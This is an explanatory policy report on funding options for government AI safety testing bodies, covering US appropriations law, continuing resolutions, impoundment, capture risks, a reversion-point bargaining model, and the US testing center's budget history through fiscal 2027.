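# Annual Appropriations or Mandatory Funding for Government AI Safety Bodies: Stability, Oversight and Capture

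## How government bodies get their money

A government AI safety body tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and reports its findings to officials, the developers and sometimes the public. Most are small units inside much larger departments. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Its US counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was called CAISSI in press reports by November 2026. In this report, "the US center" refers to that body under all three names.

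A legislature can fund an AI safety body by voting it money every year, by writing the money into a law that stays in force until someone changes it, or by charging the firms whose models the body tests. The choice affects how far ahead the body can hire, how quickly elected politicians can redirect or close it, and who can pressure it over its findings. The United States has funded agencies in all three ways for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from its budget law.

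### One dollar, from request to paycheck

*Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes how agencies request money. They start work on a budget about eighteen months before the fiscal year begins, so planning for a model tester's salary in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, would have started around April 2025. Agencies send their requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, in late summer or early fall. OMB sends back revisions, which the agency may appeal, and the president submits a single request to Congress by early February. Since 1921, agencies have had no right to take their own requests directly to Congress, so a testing office that wants more money must first persuade its department and then the White House.

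Congress may ignore the administration's budget request. According to James (2026), *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, the administration asked for $9.748 billion for the Commerce Department for fiscal 2027, 12.4% less than the year before. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US center, is funded through the same bill as the FBI and NASA. The Appropriations Committee in each chamber divides a fixed total among twelve subcommittees, and any member can object on the floor to a bill that exceeds its subcommittee's share. The center therefore competes for money with prison guards and space telescopes more directly than with the government's other AI work.

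The subcommittee drafts the bill and the full committee sends it to the floor, normally with a written report. Both chambers must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. The bill gives each spending account one paragraph with a lump sum, and an agency often has a single account for all its operating costs. The breakdown by office or project usually appears only in the committee report.

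This is why a figure in the report binds an agency less than a figure in the act. The act is law, and an agency that spends beyond the account's amount, purpose or period breaks it. Within the account, Saturno notes, an agency can generally move money from one activity to another without new legal authority, though it often has to notify the committees. If the report lists a sum for AI testing and the agency spends half of it on other work that the account covers, it has gone against the committee's wishes but has not broken the law. For a long time, the risk of displeasing the committee was enough to deter this, since the same committee would write next year's bill. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) concludes that this deterrent no longer works, and that the Trump administration frequently ignored report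 language over the past year. The Center is a think tank and a sharp critic of the administration, but its view of the law is the standard one. Congress can make the figure binding by naming the office and the sum in the act itself, and sometimes does.

After the president signs, OMB must apportion the dollar before the agency can spend it, which means releasing the account in installments by period or purpose. Apportionment is meant to keep agencies from running out of money before the fiscal year ends, and an employee who commits more than OMB has released faces administrative or even criminal penalties. The agency can then commit the dollar by hiring the tester, and the Treasury then pays it out.

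Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) argues that OMB now uses apportionment to set policy. The advocacy group counted 164 appropriations for fiscal 2026 that OMB released at least 30 days after the legal deadline, and 182 apportionments that tied the money to a separate spending plan needing OMB's approval. These counts of documents don't show how much money was lost, and none of the 182 apportionments concerned a Commerce Department account.

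### Discretionary money, mandatory money and what lies between

The salary dollar above is discretionary. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 put the distinction between discretionary and mandatory funding into law. **Discretionary funding** is money that a body can spend only because an appropriations act provides it, normally for one year. **Mandatory funding**, which the statute calls direct spending, comes from another law and continues without a yearly vote until that law changes or expires. Entitlements also count as mandatory under the statute, even when a yearly appropriations act provides the money.

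An **entitlement** is money that the law obliges the government to pay to any person or government that meets set criteria. For Social Security pensions, for example, a formula sets each payment, and total spending is the sum of those payments. Most mandatory money takes this form, and mandatory programs, not counting interest, made up about 70% of federal outlays in fiscal 2021. People therefore tend to use "entitlement" and "mandatory" interchangeably, which causes confusion when somebody proposes "mandatory funding" for an agency. Mandatory funding for an AI testing laboratory would not be an entitlement, because the laboratory has no class of claimants or benefit formula, only staff, computers and contracts to pay for. Even at the Social Security Administration, the pensions are an entitlement, but Congress sets a yearly spending limit for the staff who process them.

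The realistic alternative to a yearly vote is a standing or multiyear appropriation, which is a law outside the yearly acts that gives the office a stated sum for each of several years, or indefinitely. An authorization, which creates a body or permits funding for it, supplies no money by itself. Mandatory funding need not be permanent. Congress has to renew the mandatory money for children's health insurance and the main cash welfare program periodically. Appropriators control discretionary money, while mandatory money belongs to the committees that write the underlying policy, which have no fixed date each year for reviewing it.

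Several arrangements sit between the poles. It helps to ask of each what Congress must do for next year's money to arrive.

Whether an agency can spend its **user fees** without an annual appropriation depends on the wording of the statute. Budget law treats some fees as collections that the agency can usually spend without further action by Congress, and others as receipts that stay in the Treasury until an appropriation releases them. A regulator funded entirely by industry fees can therefore still shut down if the yearly appropriations bill fails. Congress may also limit spending from a dedicated **trust fund**, even though the law reserves the money for a purpose. The Justice Department's Crime Victims Fund, for instance, has a cap in the yearly act, and the administration's 2027 request would lower that cap by $50 million.

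Congress can also relax the annual schedule while still voting on the money. It can make an appropriation available for several years, or "until expended," so that agencies can still use unspent money after the fiscal year ends on September 30. It can also pass an **advance appropriation**, which provides money for a later fiscal year. James reports that agencies funded in the same bill as the Commerce Department had $1.391 billion in advance appropriations for fiscal 2026, from two laws Congress passed in 2021 and 2022. That money did not depend on the fiscal 2026 bill, but Congress would have to vote again to provide more.

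The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has never gone through the appropriations process. It covers its costs from fees and from income on the securities it owns.

### When no bill passes

If an agency has no appropriation on October 1, the Antideficiency Act, which dates back to 1870, forbids it to commit money it does not have. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti concluded in two opinions, in 1980 and 1981, that agencies in this position must send most staff home. Work that protects human life or property may continue, but it is unclear whether testing an AI model before its release would qualify.

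Lapses have become common. The government shut down for 43 days in the fall of 2025. A shorter lapse began in January 2026, when six of the twelve bills were still unfinished. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a third, confined to the Department of Homeland Security, that lasted from February 14 to April 30. The Commerce Department avoided the January lapse because the president had signed its bill on January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year.

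Congress usually avoids a lapse by passing a **continuing resolution (CR)**, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running for a set period. A CR normally provides money at last year's rate and carries over last year's conditions. It also typically bans "new starts," projects that had no money the year before. Agencies that need more can ask for an exception, known as an anomaly, but Congress must write each one into the law.

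A rate frozen at last year's level constrains an office that is supposed to grow with the technology, and an office that Congress has only just created may have no previous rate to continue. The freeze helps a body whose budget the president wants to cut. NASA, for example, stays at $24.4 billion under the current CR, although the administration had requested $18.8 billion (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). That CR runs out on December 11, 2026. None of the twelve bills for fiscal 2027 had become law by the end of November, and senators were expecting another stopgap into February or March.

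In *Federal Budget*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted 47 continuing resolutions (CRs) between fiscal 2010 and 2022, lasting from 1 to 176 days. Congress had needed at least one in all but 3 of the previous 46 years. GAO also examined three programs in the Departments of Agriculture, Education, and Health and Human Services. Agriculture officials told GAO that hiring slowed or paused during a CR, and colleges that depended on an Education Department grant could not plan because they learned the final amounts so late. Yet all three programs kept operating without major disruption.

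GAO's *Continuing Resolutions* found that agencies issued the same grant or contract several times, in pieces, as each CR released more money. After a long CR, they had to spend a year's money in the remaining months. At the Defense Department, GAO found that civilian hiring generally slowed during CRs, and that the military services had begun starting service contracts after the first quarter to avoid CRs. In a later survey of the department, 36 of 74 weapons and equipment programs reported effects on their schedules, though GAO cautioned that in many cases the data do not allow a precise measure of the damage.

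Most of this evidence comes from officials describing their own programs, and GAO did not choose its cases to represent the government as a whole. None of the cases resembles a small technical office competing with AI companies for staff. Still, the pattern is consistent. CRs rarely stop work that is already under way, but they regularly delay hiring and new contracts. These delays are a mild problem for a long-established grant program, but would presumably be a bigger one for an office that has to recruit engineers and buy computing time for next spring's models. Officials at three of the agencies in the earlier GAO review said that funding available for more than one year helped.

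### Strings, cancellations and withheld money

Congress can direct how an agency spends its money without changing the total. A **rider** is a clause in an appropriations act that forbids or requires a particular use of the money. It may apply to one account or to every agency in the act, and it normally expires at the end of the fiscal year. House and Senate rules discourage lawmaking in spending bills, but either chamber can waive its rules, and an enacted rider has the force of law. For example, OMB proposed a rule that would change how agencies award federal grants, and critics feared that politics would displace merit. The Senate added a clause to the current CR that stops OMB from implementing the rule while the CR lasts. A similar rider could bar a testing body from spending money on one category of risk, or require it to do so.

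The executive can also control funding through **impoundment**, which means withholding or delaying money that Congress has provided. After President Nixon withheld funds on a large scale, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which lets the president propose a **rescission**, or cancellation, and hold the money back for up to 45 days while Congress considers it. If Congress does not pass a bill agreeing to the cancellation, the money "shall be made available for obligation," meaning the agency can commit it again.

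The dispute is over requests to cancel money that has fewer than 45 days left before it expires. On August 28, 2025, President Trump proposed to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that was due to lapse at the end of September. Budget lawyers call this a **pocket rescission**, a request made so late that the money expires while Congress is still entitled to consider it. No president had tried one in nearly 50 years, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026).

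The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) describes OMB's and GAO's competing readings of the Act. OMB points out that the Act lets the president withhold funds for 45 days after proposing a rescission and doesn't expressly require an earlier release. It adds that Congress barred the president from delaying funds into the next fiscal year but set no such limit on proposed rescissions. GAO answers that expired money cannot be "made available" to an agency, so the duty to release funds must take effect while there is still time to spend them. GAO also compares pocket rescissions to the line-item veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1998 because it let a president undo enacted law alone. I think GAO's reading is stronger, since under OMB's the duty to release funds would have no effect for about six weeks of every year.

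The courts have not settled the question. On September 3, 2025, a federal district court ordered the administration to commit the money. The Supreme Court then let the withholding stand, and the funds expired. Its brief order rested on a preliminary view that the 1974 act does not allow private groups to bring such a suit, and the Court said this was not a final ruling on the merits. If that view holds, enforcement falls largely to the head of GAO, and the White House says it does not feel bound by that office. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law (2026)*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes appropriations law in general as often exempt from judicial review.

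A year later the president did the same to domestic programs, with five days left. GAO's decision of September 29, 2026, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, covers the 11 accounts involved and holds that the president "may not force the expiration" of money that Congress has not rescinded. States, housing groups and education grantees have sued over the roughly $810 million at stake. The judge in the housing case paused the deadline for canceling the grants, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026).

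The tactic works only on money that expires, so it threatens one-year funds every September but not funds that remain available until spent. Apportionment can also apply to mandatory money. Protect Democracy's list of accounts with binding spending plans includes the cash welfare program, which has mandatory funding. A standing appropriation would therefore spare an office the yearly vote, but OMB could still control its spending through apportionment.

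### Stability, responsiveness and capture

**Stability** has three parts, and a body can have one without the others. Its funding may be predictable, so that managers know in spring roughly what they will have in the fall. It may be able to make commitments lasting several years, which it needs to do to sign a long lease on computing power or offer a scientist a permanent post. And it may survive changes of government. An agency can last for decades on stopgap funding without ever being able to promise anyone a second year. A five-year lump sum allows longer commitments but ends on a known date.

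**Responsiveness** is how easily and quickly elected overseers can change what a body does. Annual appropriations let Congress hold a hearing, issue a committee report, attach a rider and set a new total every year. The president can use the budget request and apportionment. Congress and the president often want different things, so a body can be responsive to one at the other's expense.

**Industry capture** means that a body comes to serve the firms it tests or regulates instead of the public. Fees from those firms are the obvious risk, but a testing office may also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Taxpayer funding does not remove either of these other risks.

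**Political capture** means that officials who control a body's money or staff bend its findings or priorities to suit themselves. It is hard to tell apart from democratic direction because both use the same controls over money and staff. A law that openly tells an office to test for biological risks first is democratic direction, while a hint that next year's budget depends on a reassuring result is capture. Priorities set quietly, through a footnote in an apportionment that few people read, fall somewhere in between. Protect Democracy counted 219 apportionments in fiscal 2026 that made executive orders binding on how agencies used their money. The group regards them as a usurpation of Congress's power, but an elected president's defenders could call the same footnotes supervision.

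## What each kind of funding is expected to do to a safety body

Supporters of a yearly budget vote worry mainly that a testing body's experts will go wrong, while supporters of a secure budget worry more about the politicians who control the money and the companies that lobby them. Both sides developed their arguments about regulators, which can fine firms or ban products. Most AI testing bodies can't do either, but a report that a model is unsafe can still cost a company money or embarrass a government, so the arguments largely apply to them too.

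### The case for a yearly vote

Legislators delegate technical work to specialists because they lack the time and knowledge to do it themselves, and the specialists then know more about the work than the legislators do. The political economists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast made this gap central to their work on agencies in the late 1980s. The gap is unusually wide in AI testing, where few members of Congress could judge whether a laboratory chose the right test for biological weapons risk or stopped looking too soon.

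Closer supervision helps only a little. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, point out that agencies take millions of actions a day, so politicians see few of the decisions that go against their wishes. Constituents rarely write to praise an agency, and the press covers agencies mostly when something has failed.

Congress cannot easily correct an agency by amending its founding law, since both chambers and the president must agree. With annual appropriations, by contrast, Congress can stop an agency by doing nothing. Metzger (2021) writes in *Taking Appropriations Seriously* that appropriations matter more and more because partisan division has blocked so much ordinary legislation. *Congress's Vital Power of the Purse*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, says that Congress has handed much of its lawmaking authority to the executive over a century but still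 has leverage over presidents through appropriations.

The last step is that agencies anticipate what Congress will reward. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, describes appropriations subcommittees channeling money to agencies that serve congressional constituencies. Managers who know what earns a larger budget can act on it without a hearing or formal instruction. If all of this holds, a testing body that must ask for money every year will stay close to what members of Congress want, and voters can punish those members if they disagree.

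This last step is also the weakest part of the argument. Constituents include companies, and a subcommittee that rewards service to constituents may reward a testing office for going easy on an AI developer in the chairman's district. The evidence is also hard to interpret, because an agency that Congress never disciplines may be perfectly obedient, or Congress may not be watching it.

Cutting the budget is also an imprecise way to punish an agency. In *The "Power of the Purse" and Its Implications for Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Ting (2001) models a legislature that sets a budget and an agency that then chooses policies the legislature cannot see. The agency dislikes work and has its own policy views, so it may cheat, and the legislature can audit it to recover the slack. Ting finds that when the legislature wants more done than the agency does, it has to choose between good policy with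 some waste and worse policy without it. A committee that suspects its AI testing office of idleness can cut the office's budget, but some models may then go untested.

### The case for a secure budget

Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, starts from the problem that a few firms have far more at stake in a regulator's decisions than any member of the public does, so the firms organize and the public mostly doesn't. Lawyers have usually called an agency independent if the president cannot freely fire its head. Barkow argues that this definition misses much of what protects an agency from one-sided lobbying, and identifies five neglected design features that can even out the political pressure.

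Applied to money, this reasoning suggests that a company could weaken a small testing office more easily if its funding is appropriated annually. The office's budget is often one line in a committee report on a bill worth many billions of dollars, and no member has to vote on that line separately. The company needs to persuade only a few members of one subcommittee, or their staff, and few reporters will notice a budget that falls from $10 million to $6 million. It can try again every year, and a cut can last because a continuing resolution normally carries forward the previous year's rate. Cutting a standing appropriation would require a new law, passed by both chambers and signed by the president. Congress can put the cut in a large bill, but it would at least appear in the text of the law.

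A secure budget closes only this route, and companies can still press the White House, for example. In *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow, Bagley adds that rebuilding an agency that firms have already captured may be politically infeasible. That doubt applies less to AI bodies whose founding laws Congress has yet to write. Bagley proposes a body inside the executive branch that would investigate and document capture. In the boldest version, the executive would have to carry out the body's recommendations unless Congress formally objected.

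The political scientist Terry Moe gave a different reason for insulating an agency. The politicians who create it expect to lose office someday, and any control they keep will pass to opponents who may want the agency gone. They may therefore accept less control now so that their successors have less later. A Congress worried about AI-assisted weapons could appropriate five years' money at once, knowing that it could not easily take the money back if the office disappointed it. The drawback is serious in a field that moves this fast, because a law that supplies money usually also specifies what the money is for, and the founders' idea of what needs testing will become outdated. Opponents also help to write the law and can bargain for a small sum or an early expiry date.

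A permanent legal duty does not insulate a safety body unless the law also provides the money. *Disappropriation* (Lawrence 2020) describes cases in which Congress wrote payment commitments into permanent law and then failed to appropriate the funds, so the government broke its promises. An office required by law to test every advanced model would be in a similar position if its money still depended on a yearly vote.

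User fees bypass the yearly vote when the statute lets the agency spend them directly, but they make the agency dependent on the firms that pay. How much this matters depends on who sets the rate and whether a firm can avoid the fee by declining to submit its model. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so if they paid voluntarily, managers there would know that losing one company would greatly reduce the agency's budget.

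### The budget that arrives if nobody agrees

Both arguments depend on what happens when Congress and the president fail to agree. The budget a body gets if no new law passes is its **reversion point**. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built the standard model of how the reversion point affects a negotiation. The model applies naturally to local spending referendums, in which officials (the "setter") propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. Voters therefore compare the proposal with the reversion point. If the reversion point is bad enough, the setter can win approval for a budget far from what voters want.

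Suppose each side prefers sums closer to its ideal and accepts any offer at least as good for it as the reversion point. A side whose ideal is *v*, facing a reversion point *r*, will accept anything between *r* and 2*v* − *r*, which is as far from *v* as *r* is. The setter then picks the sum closest to its own ideal that every other side will accept.

Suppose the House now makes the funding offer for an AI testing office. The House wants $5 million, the Senate $20 million and the President $27 million. Either the Senate or the President can refuse the offer.

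| Reversion point | Senate accepts | President accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (no stopgap) | $0 to $40m | $0 to $54m | $5m |
| $10m (a CR) | $10m to $30m | $10m to $44m | $10m |
| $20m (standing appropriation) | $20m only | $20m to $34m | $20m |
| $40m (larger standing appropriation) | $0 to $40m | $14m to $40m | $14m |

If the body gets no money without a new appropriation, the Senate and the President settle for $5 million, a quarter or less of what they want, because the alternative is zero. A veto is of little use to a president who wants more money than Congress has offered. Under the CR, the House cannot get agreement to anything below $10 million and has no reason to offer more.

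The standing $20 million also survives, as would any other standing sum between $5 million and $27 million, because at least one side would block any change. A standing $40 million would not hold. All three sides think it is too high, and because the other two want it reduced, the House can push the budget down to $14 million. A sponsor who writes too high a figure into law could therefore end up with less than a modest figure would have secured.

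Suppose next that a frightening incident persuades the Senate and the President that the office needs $50 million, while the House still wants $5 million. The standing budget stays at $20 million, because any increase needs the House's agreement. The deadlock that protected the office from cuts now stops it from growing. A yearly vote would do no better, since the office would still get $5 million without a stopgap and $10 million under one.

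A secure budget leaves the office with less money when the side making the offer wants to expand it. Suppose the Senate makes the offer and wants $50 million, the President agrees, and the House wants $15 million but can only accept or refuse. If the office gets nothing without a deal, the House will accept up to $30 million, which is as far from its preferred figure as zero is, so the office gets $30 million. If the office has a standing $20 million, the House will refuse anything higher. The threat of having no budget helps whoever makes the offer, which here is the side that wants the office to grow.

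Oregon's schools went through something close to this experiment. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, studied elections in which voters approved or rejected school districts' operating levies. Before 1987, a district that lost its vote often fell back to zero or very little. From 1987 through 1990, it fell back to at least the previous year's spending. As the model predicts, this change sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. But Oregon's arrangement resembled a CR more than a permanent appropriation, and a school board's relationship with its voters is very different from Congress's relationship with a president.

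### Where the model stops

The model's most serious omission is that budgeted money may not be spent. In the United States, OMB has to release the money first, and the Trump administration has withheld money that Congress provided. If a president can do this without consequences, actual spending is the smaller of the legal budget and the amount the president is willing to spend. A body with a standing budget of $20 million would then spend nothing under a president who wanted it to spend nothing. Officials can also leave money unclaimed, as leaders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have done with funds that need no yearly vote.

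*The Crisis of Appropriations Law* calls Donald Trump's challenge to Congress's power of the purse historically aggressive, and reports that the resulting lawsuits have already led lower courts to abandon their hands-off approach. Five years earlier, *Taking Appropriations Seriously* warned that weak legal enforcement was giving presidents de facto authority over spending. Standing funding still has one advantage if it has no expiry date, because money that one president withholds remains available to the next.

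The White House can also influence an agency without withholding money. Pasachoff's *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control* identifies seven levers that OMB has from preparing the budget, overseeing how agencies carry it out and using it to run management initiatives. A standing appropriation would mainly weaken OMB's control over the agency's budget request.

The model also has the three sides bargaining over one office alone. In reality, the office's money is a small part of a much larger bill, and no president will veto that bill over a few million dollars for AI testing. The subcommittee that drafts the bill has more power over a small office than the House has in the example. A large bill also lets members trade, so a senator who wants a larger testing office can give way on something else to get it. An office with mandatory funding is left out of this yearly trading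 unless someone deliberately brings it in. Being left out is probably a bigger obstacle to its growth than anything in the arithmetic above.

The example here covers a single round, but *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extended the basic case to uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. Over ten years of 3% inflation, a fixed $20 million would lose about a quarter of its purchasing power, and the cost of testing AI models could rise much faster than prices in general.

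### What studies of many agencies have found

Carpenter (1996), in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, asked why a budget change alters a regulator's behavior. A cut might work by leaving the regulator with fewer inspectors or by signaling to managers that their overseers are unhappy. Carpenter developed and tested a statistical model of a hierarchical agency that learns from changes in its budget. He found that presidents and congressional committees controlled agencies through the signals that budget changes sent, not by making resources scarce. Hierarchy slowed the agencies' responses. Executive-branch agencies responded more strongly after 1970, which Carpenter attributes to reforms in executive oversight.

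This suggests that a small testing office with few layers of management would respond quickly to budget changes. Even a cut that eliminated no posts could change what it chooses to test. But Carpenter's evidence on how control through the budget works comes from agencies whose budgets presidents and committees can change, so it doesn't show how an agency behaves when its budget is hard to change.

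MacDonald (2010), in *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, argues that riders give congressional majorities more influence over agencies than scholars had recognized, and tests this by analyzing the volume of riders in bills. His later study, *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, covers riders that blocked regulations from 1989 to 2009. It supports the view that riders let Congress affect agencies' decisions under divided government, when it would otherwise have little influence over them.

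*Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* (Copeland, 2008), a Congressional Research Service report, sorted the regulatory riders in that year's main appropriations act by type. Some stopped an agency from finishing a particular rule, some barred regulation in a whole area, some prevented enforcement, and some held up a rule until someone had taken a specified step. Copeland also checked nine earlier years and found that some provisions had appeared every year, and a ban renewed that regularly works much like a permanent law.

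These studies of riders don't compare types of funding, but there is a legal reason to expect a difference. A rider typically covers only "funds made available by this Act," and standing money comes from another law. Congress can get around this by writing "this or any other Act," so the protection depends on how broadly members word the rider.

Carpenter and Lewis studied agency survival, which is easier to measure than influence. Their data came from the *United States Government Manual* and covered federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory commissions, research institutions and agencies meant to be temporary. Of the 398 agencies in the sample, 227, or 57%, had ended before the last day of 1997. They counted a renamed agency as ended only if its functions, staff and organization had also changed.

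Their theory treats closure as a decision politicians make while still learning about an agency. Each failure or act of disobedience adds to a running total of losses. Politicians compare that total with the losses they would expect from an average agency of the same age, and close the agency once the excess passes a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency because closure is practically irreversible and waiting brings more information. A new agency's risk of closure should therefore be fairly low at first, peak after some years, and then fall.

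The data roughly fit this shape. In the simplest estimate, the risk of closure peaked about five years after an agency's creation, and in two models that control for politics, between five and twelve years. The British and American AI bodies, both created in late 2023, will be five years old in 2028.

An agency's risk of closure was more than 60% higher when one party held both Congress and the presidency than under divided government, although this result lost statistical significance when Carpenter and Lewis measured politicians' preferences directly instead of by party. Large deficits made closure less likely, contrary to the common belief that hard times lead to closures. Carpenter and Lewis explain that closing an agency usually costs money in the short run.

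By one set of their estimates, with other factors equal, an agency that Congress created by statute faced about a third of the risk of one created by executive order and about half the risk of one that a department set up by its own order.

The study offers little evidence about funding. The only funding variable in its main models is whether an agency had its own budget line, which stands in for size and had no clear effect on survival. An agency with its own line can still depend on a yearly vote. Carpenter and Lewis also counted only formal closures. They considered it rare for politicians to starve an agency of funds without closing it, but an office that kept its name and lost most of its staff would count as a survivor in their data, which is a serious gap for AI testing bodies.

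In *Matters of Life and Death*, an early version of a study they published in 2010, Berry, Burden and Howell tracked programs instead of agencies, covering every federal discretionary program established between 1970 and 2004. They show that programs often end, and their theory is that a program is in danger when the current Congress differs ideologically from the one that enacted it. Carpenter and Lewis found a similar danger for agencies after a change in party control. Because the study includes only discretionary programs, it cannot show whether mandatory ones last longer.

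So none of these studies compares bodies that have annual funding with bodies that have standing funding. *Agency Design and Political Control*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, finds virtually no empirical work in the wider literature linking an agency's design to its political responsiveness. Researchers have mostly studied agencies one at a time, each in its own policy area, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an agency's design from the effects of its other features.

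Even a large comparison would be hard to interpret, because Congress does not assign mandatory funding at random. It may give secure budgets to bodies with powerful supporters, which would probably last longer on any kind of budget. Case studies have the same problem, but they can at least show who tried to cut or redirect a body and what stopped them. Metzger's 2011 review, *Designing Agency Independence*, described the new consumer bureau and the other bodies created after the financial crisis as an unusual chance to test theories of agency design in practice.

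### Five predictions

The predictions below assume an AI testing body that can publish findings but cannot block a product.

1. On stability, a body with standing or multiyear money will keep its budget through CRs, shutdowns and changes in Congress more reliably than a body on a yearly vote. The advantage will mostly disappear if the president refuses to spend the money, or if opponents of the body control both Congress and the White House.

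2. On growth, a standing budget will stay near its original figure, and shrink after inflation, even when the work expands. Yearly budgets will move further in both directions, and the largest increases will go to bodies with a champion on the appropriations subcommittee.

3. On responsiveness, a body on a yearly vote will change its priorities sooner after an election or a hint from appropriators, even if little money is involved. A body with standing money will follow Congress more slowly, but it will follow the White House almost as quickly if the president can replace its head.

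4. On industry capture, secure public money will make it harder for companies to weaken a body through quiet budget cuts, but will do nothing about its need for access to their models or its staff's hopes of a job there. Fees will increase the companies' influence where they help to negotiate the terms or can avoid paying, and much less where the law sets the rate and compels payment.

5. On political capture, standing money will shift influence from Congress to the president. Where the president controls the body's leadership and the release of its funds, its findings and priorities will bend to the White House about as often as those of a body on a yearly vote, and Congress will have fewer ways to object.

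## The US center for testing AI models, funded by a yearly vote

The US center has no appropriation of its own. The Commerce Department created it inside NIST in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. NIST pays for it from its main research account, which also covers quantum physics, cybersecurity and fire safety. Congress votes on that account every year, but the center's share appears only in the statements that accompany the bill. For fiscal 2026, negotiators allowed $10 million for the center, about one dollar in every 8,000 of a bill that James puts at $82.6 billion.

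### The sums, year by year

The table gives the center's own figure where there is one and NIST's otherwise. The last column shows when the full-year funding became law and how far into the fiscal year that was.

| Fiscal year | Request | House | Senate | Final sum | Full-year money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None; the center did not exist | None | None | Up to $10m | March 9, 2024 (160 days late) |
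| 2025 | Close to $50m | Bill never enacted | Bill never enacted | No separate sum; full-year CR | March 15, 2025 (165 days late) |
| 2026 | NIST cut by $325m | Up to $10m | $6m | Up to $10m | January 23, 2026 (114 days late) |
| 2027 | $27m | NIST laboratories cut to $725m | NIST total of $1.1bn | None yet; CR to December 11 | Still waiting |

Congress drafted its fiscal 2024 bills before the center existed, and negotiators added as much as $10 million for it at the end. The Biden administration then asked for close to $50 million for fiscal 2025. Congress finished none of that year's bills and instead passed a continuing resolution (CR) for the whole year, which President Trump signed in March 2025. A full-year CR lacks the usual statement dividing up each account, so NIST and the Commerce Department could decide how much of NIST's laboratory money, which stayed at $857.2 million, reached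 the center.

For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked for $325 million less for NIST. Its stated reason, MeriTalk reported, was that the agency had funded curricula that "advance a radical climate agenda." Appropriators in both chambers rejected the cut. The Senate committee approved its bill 19 to 10 on July 17, 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*). The committee's report, *Senate Report 119-44*, set aside $6 million for the center. House appropriators recommended up to $10 million and asked the center to measure the capabilities of leading Chinese models, compare them with American ones, look for vulnerabilities and estimate the gap between the two countries.

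The final statement took the House figure. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, it gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement and allows "up to" $10 million for the center. This wording sets a minimum for NIST's AI work but only a maximum for the center, so NIST could have given the center nothing without contradicting the text. NIST seems to have slightly exceeded the maximum, since its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records an existing base of $11 million for the center. Rounding or a different way of counting might explain the extra million, and in any case the statement is not law.

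The center did well in a year when NIST's laboratories lost money. NIST's total funding rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a briefing by two NIST officials, shows that projects chosen by individual members of Congress account for $663 million of the total. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13.25 million.

The administration's fiscal 2027 request would more than double the center's budget, to $27 million, and add 34 posts for AI work. Most of NIST's other research would shrink, with quantum science down 32% and biotechnology down 35%. NIST's total budget would fall by 53.8%, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on the request. Two-thirds of that drop comes from removing the members' projects, and without them the cut is about 28%. A second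 briefing by Gates and Szakal, in June, puts the center's requested budget at $28 million, apparently because it also counts an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work.

So the administration wanted to cut NIST in both years but championed the center in the second. The House bill is less helpful to the center. It gives NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested and $119 million less than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The bill also adds $274.6 million to the account for members' local projects. A larger center would have to take its money from laboratories whose funding is already falling.

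The Senate was much slower. Its committee planned to take up the bill on June 4, 2026, but postponed. *Senate Appropriators Postpone Their Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Spending Bills* (Kuo, 2026) reports that a dispute over a "weaponization fund" at the Justice Department was believed to be one reason. That fund has nothing to do with AI testing, but the same bill funds the Justice and Commerce Departments, and the testing center is part of Commerce. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

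That bill provides $1.1 billion for NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of it, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, mentions AI among the fields the money should support but gives no separate sum for the center. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* finds that most of the Senate's civilian research figures stay close to fiscal 2026 levels. If the center follows that pattern, its funding will be closer to $10 million than $27 million.

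The foundation, an advocacy group, also says other requests are competing for attention before the new Congress arrives. The administration asked for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control on the day the Senate bill came out, and within a week it wanted $50.1 billion. An extra $16 million for AI testing is too small to hold up a deal, and few members will notice if negotiators drop it.

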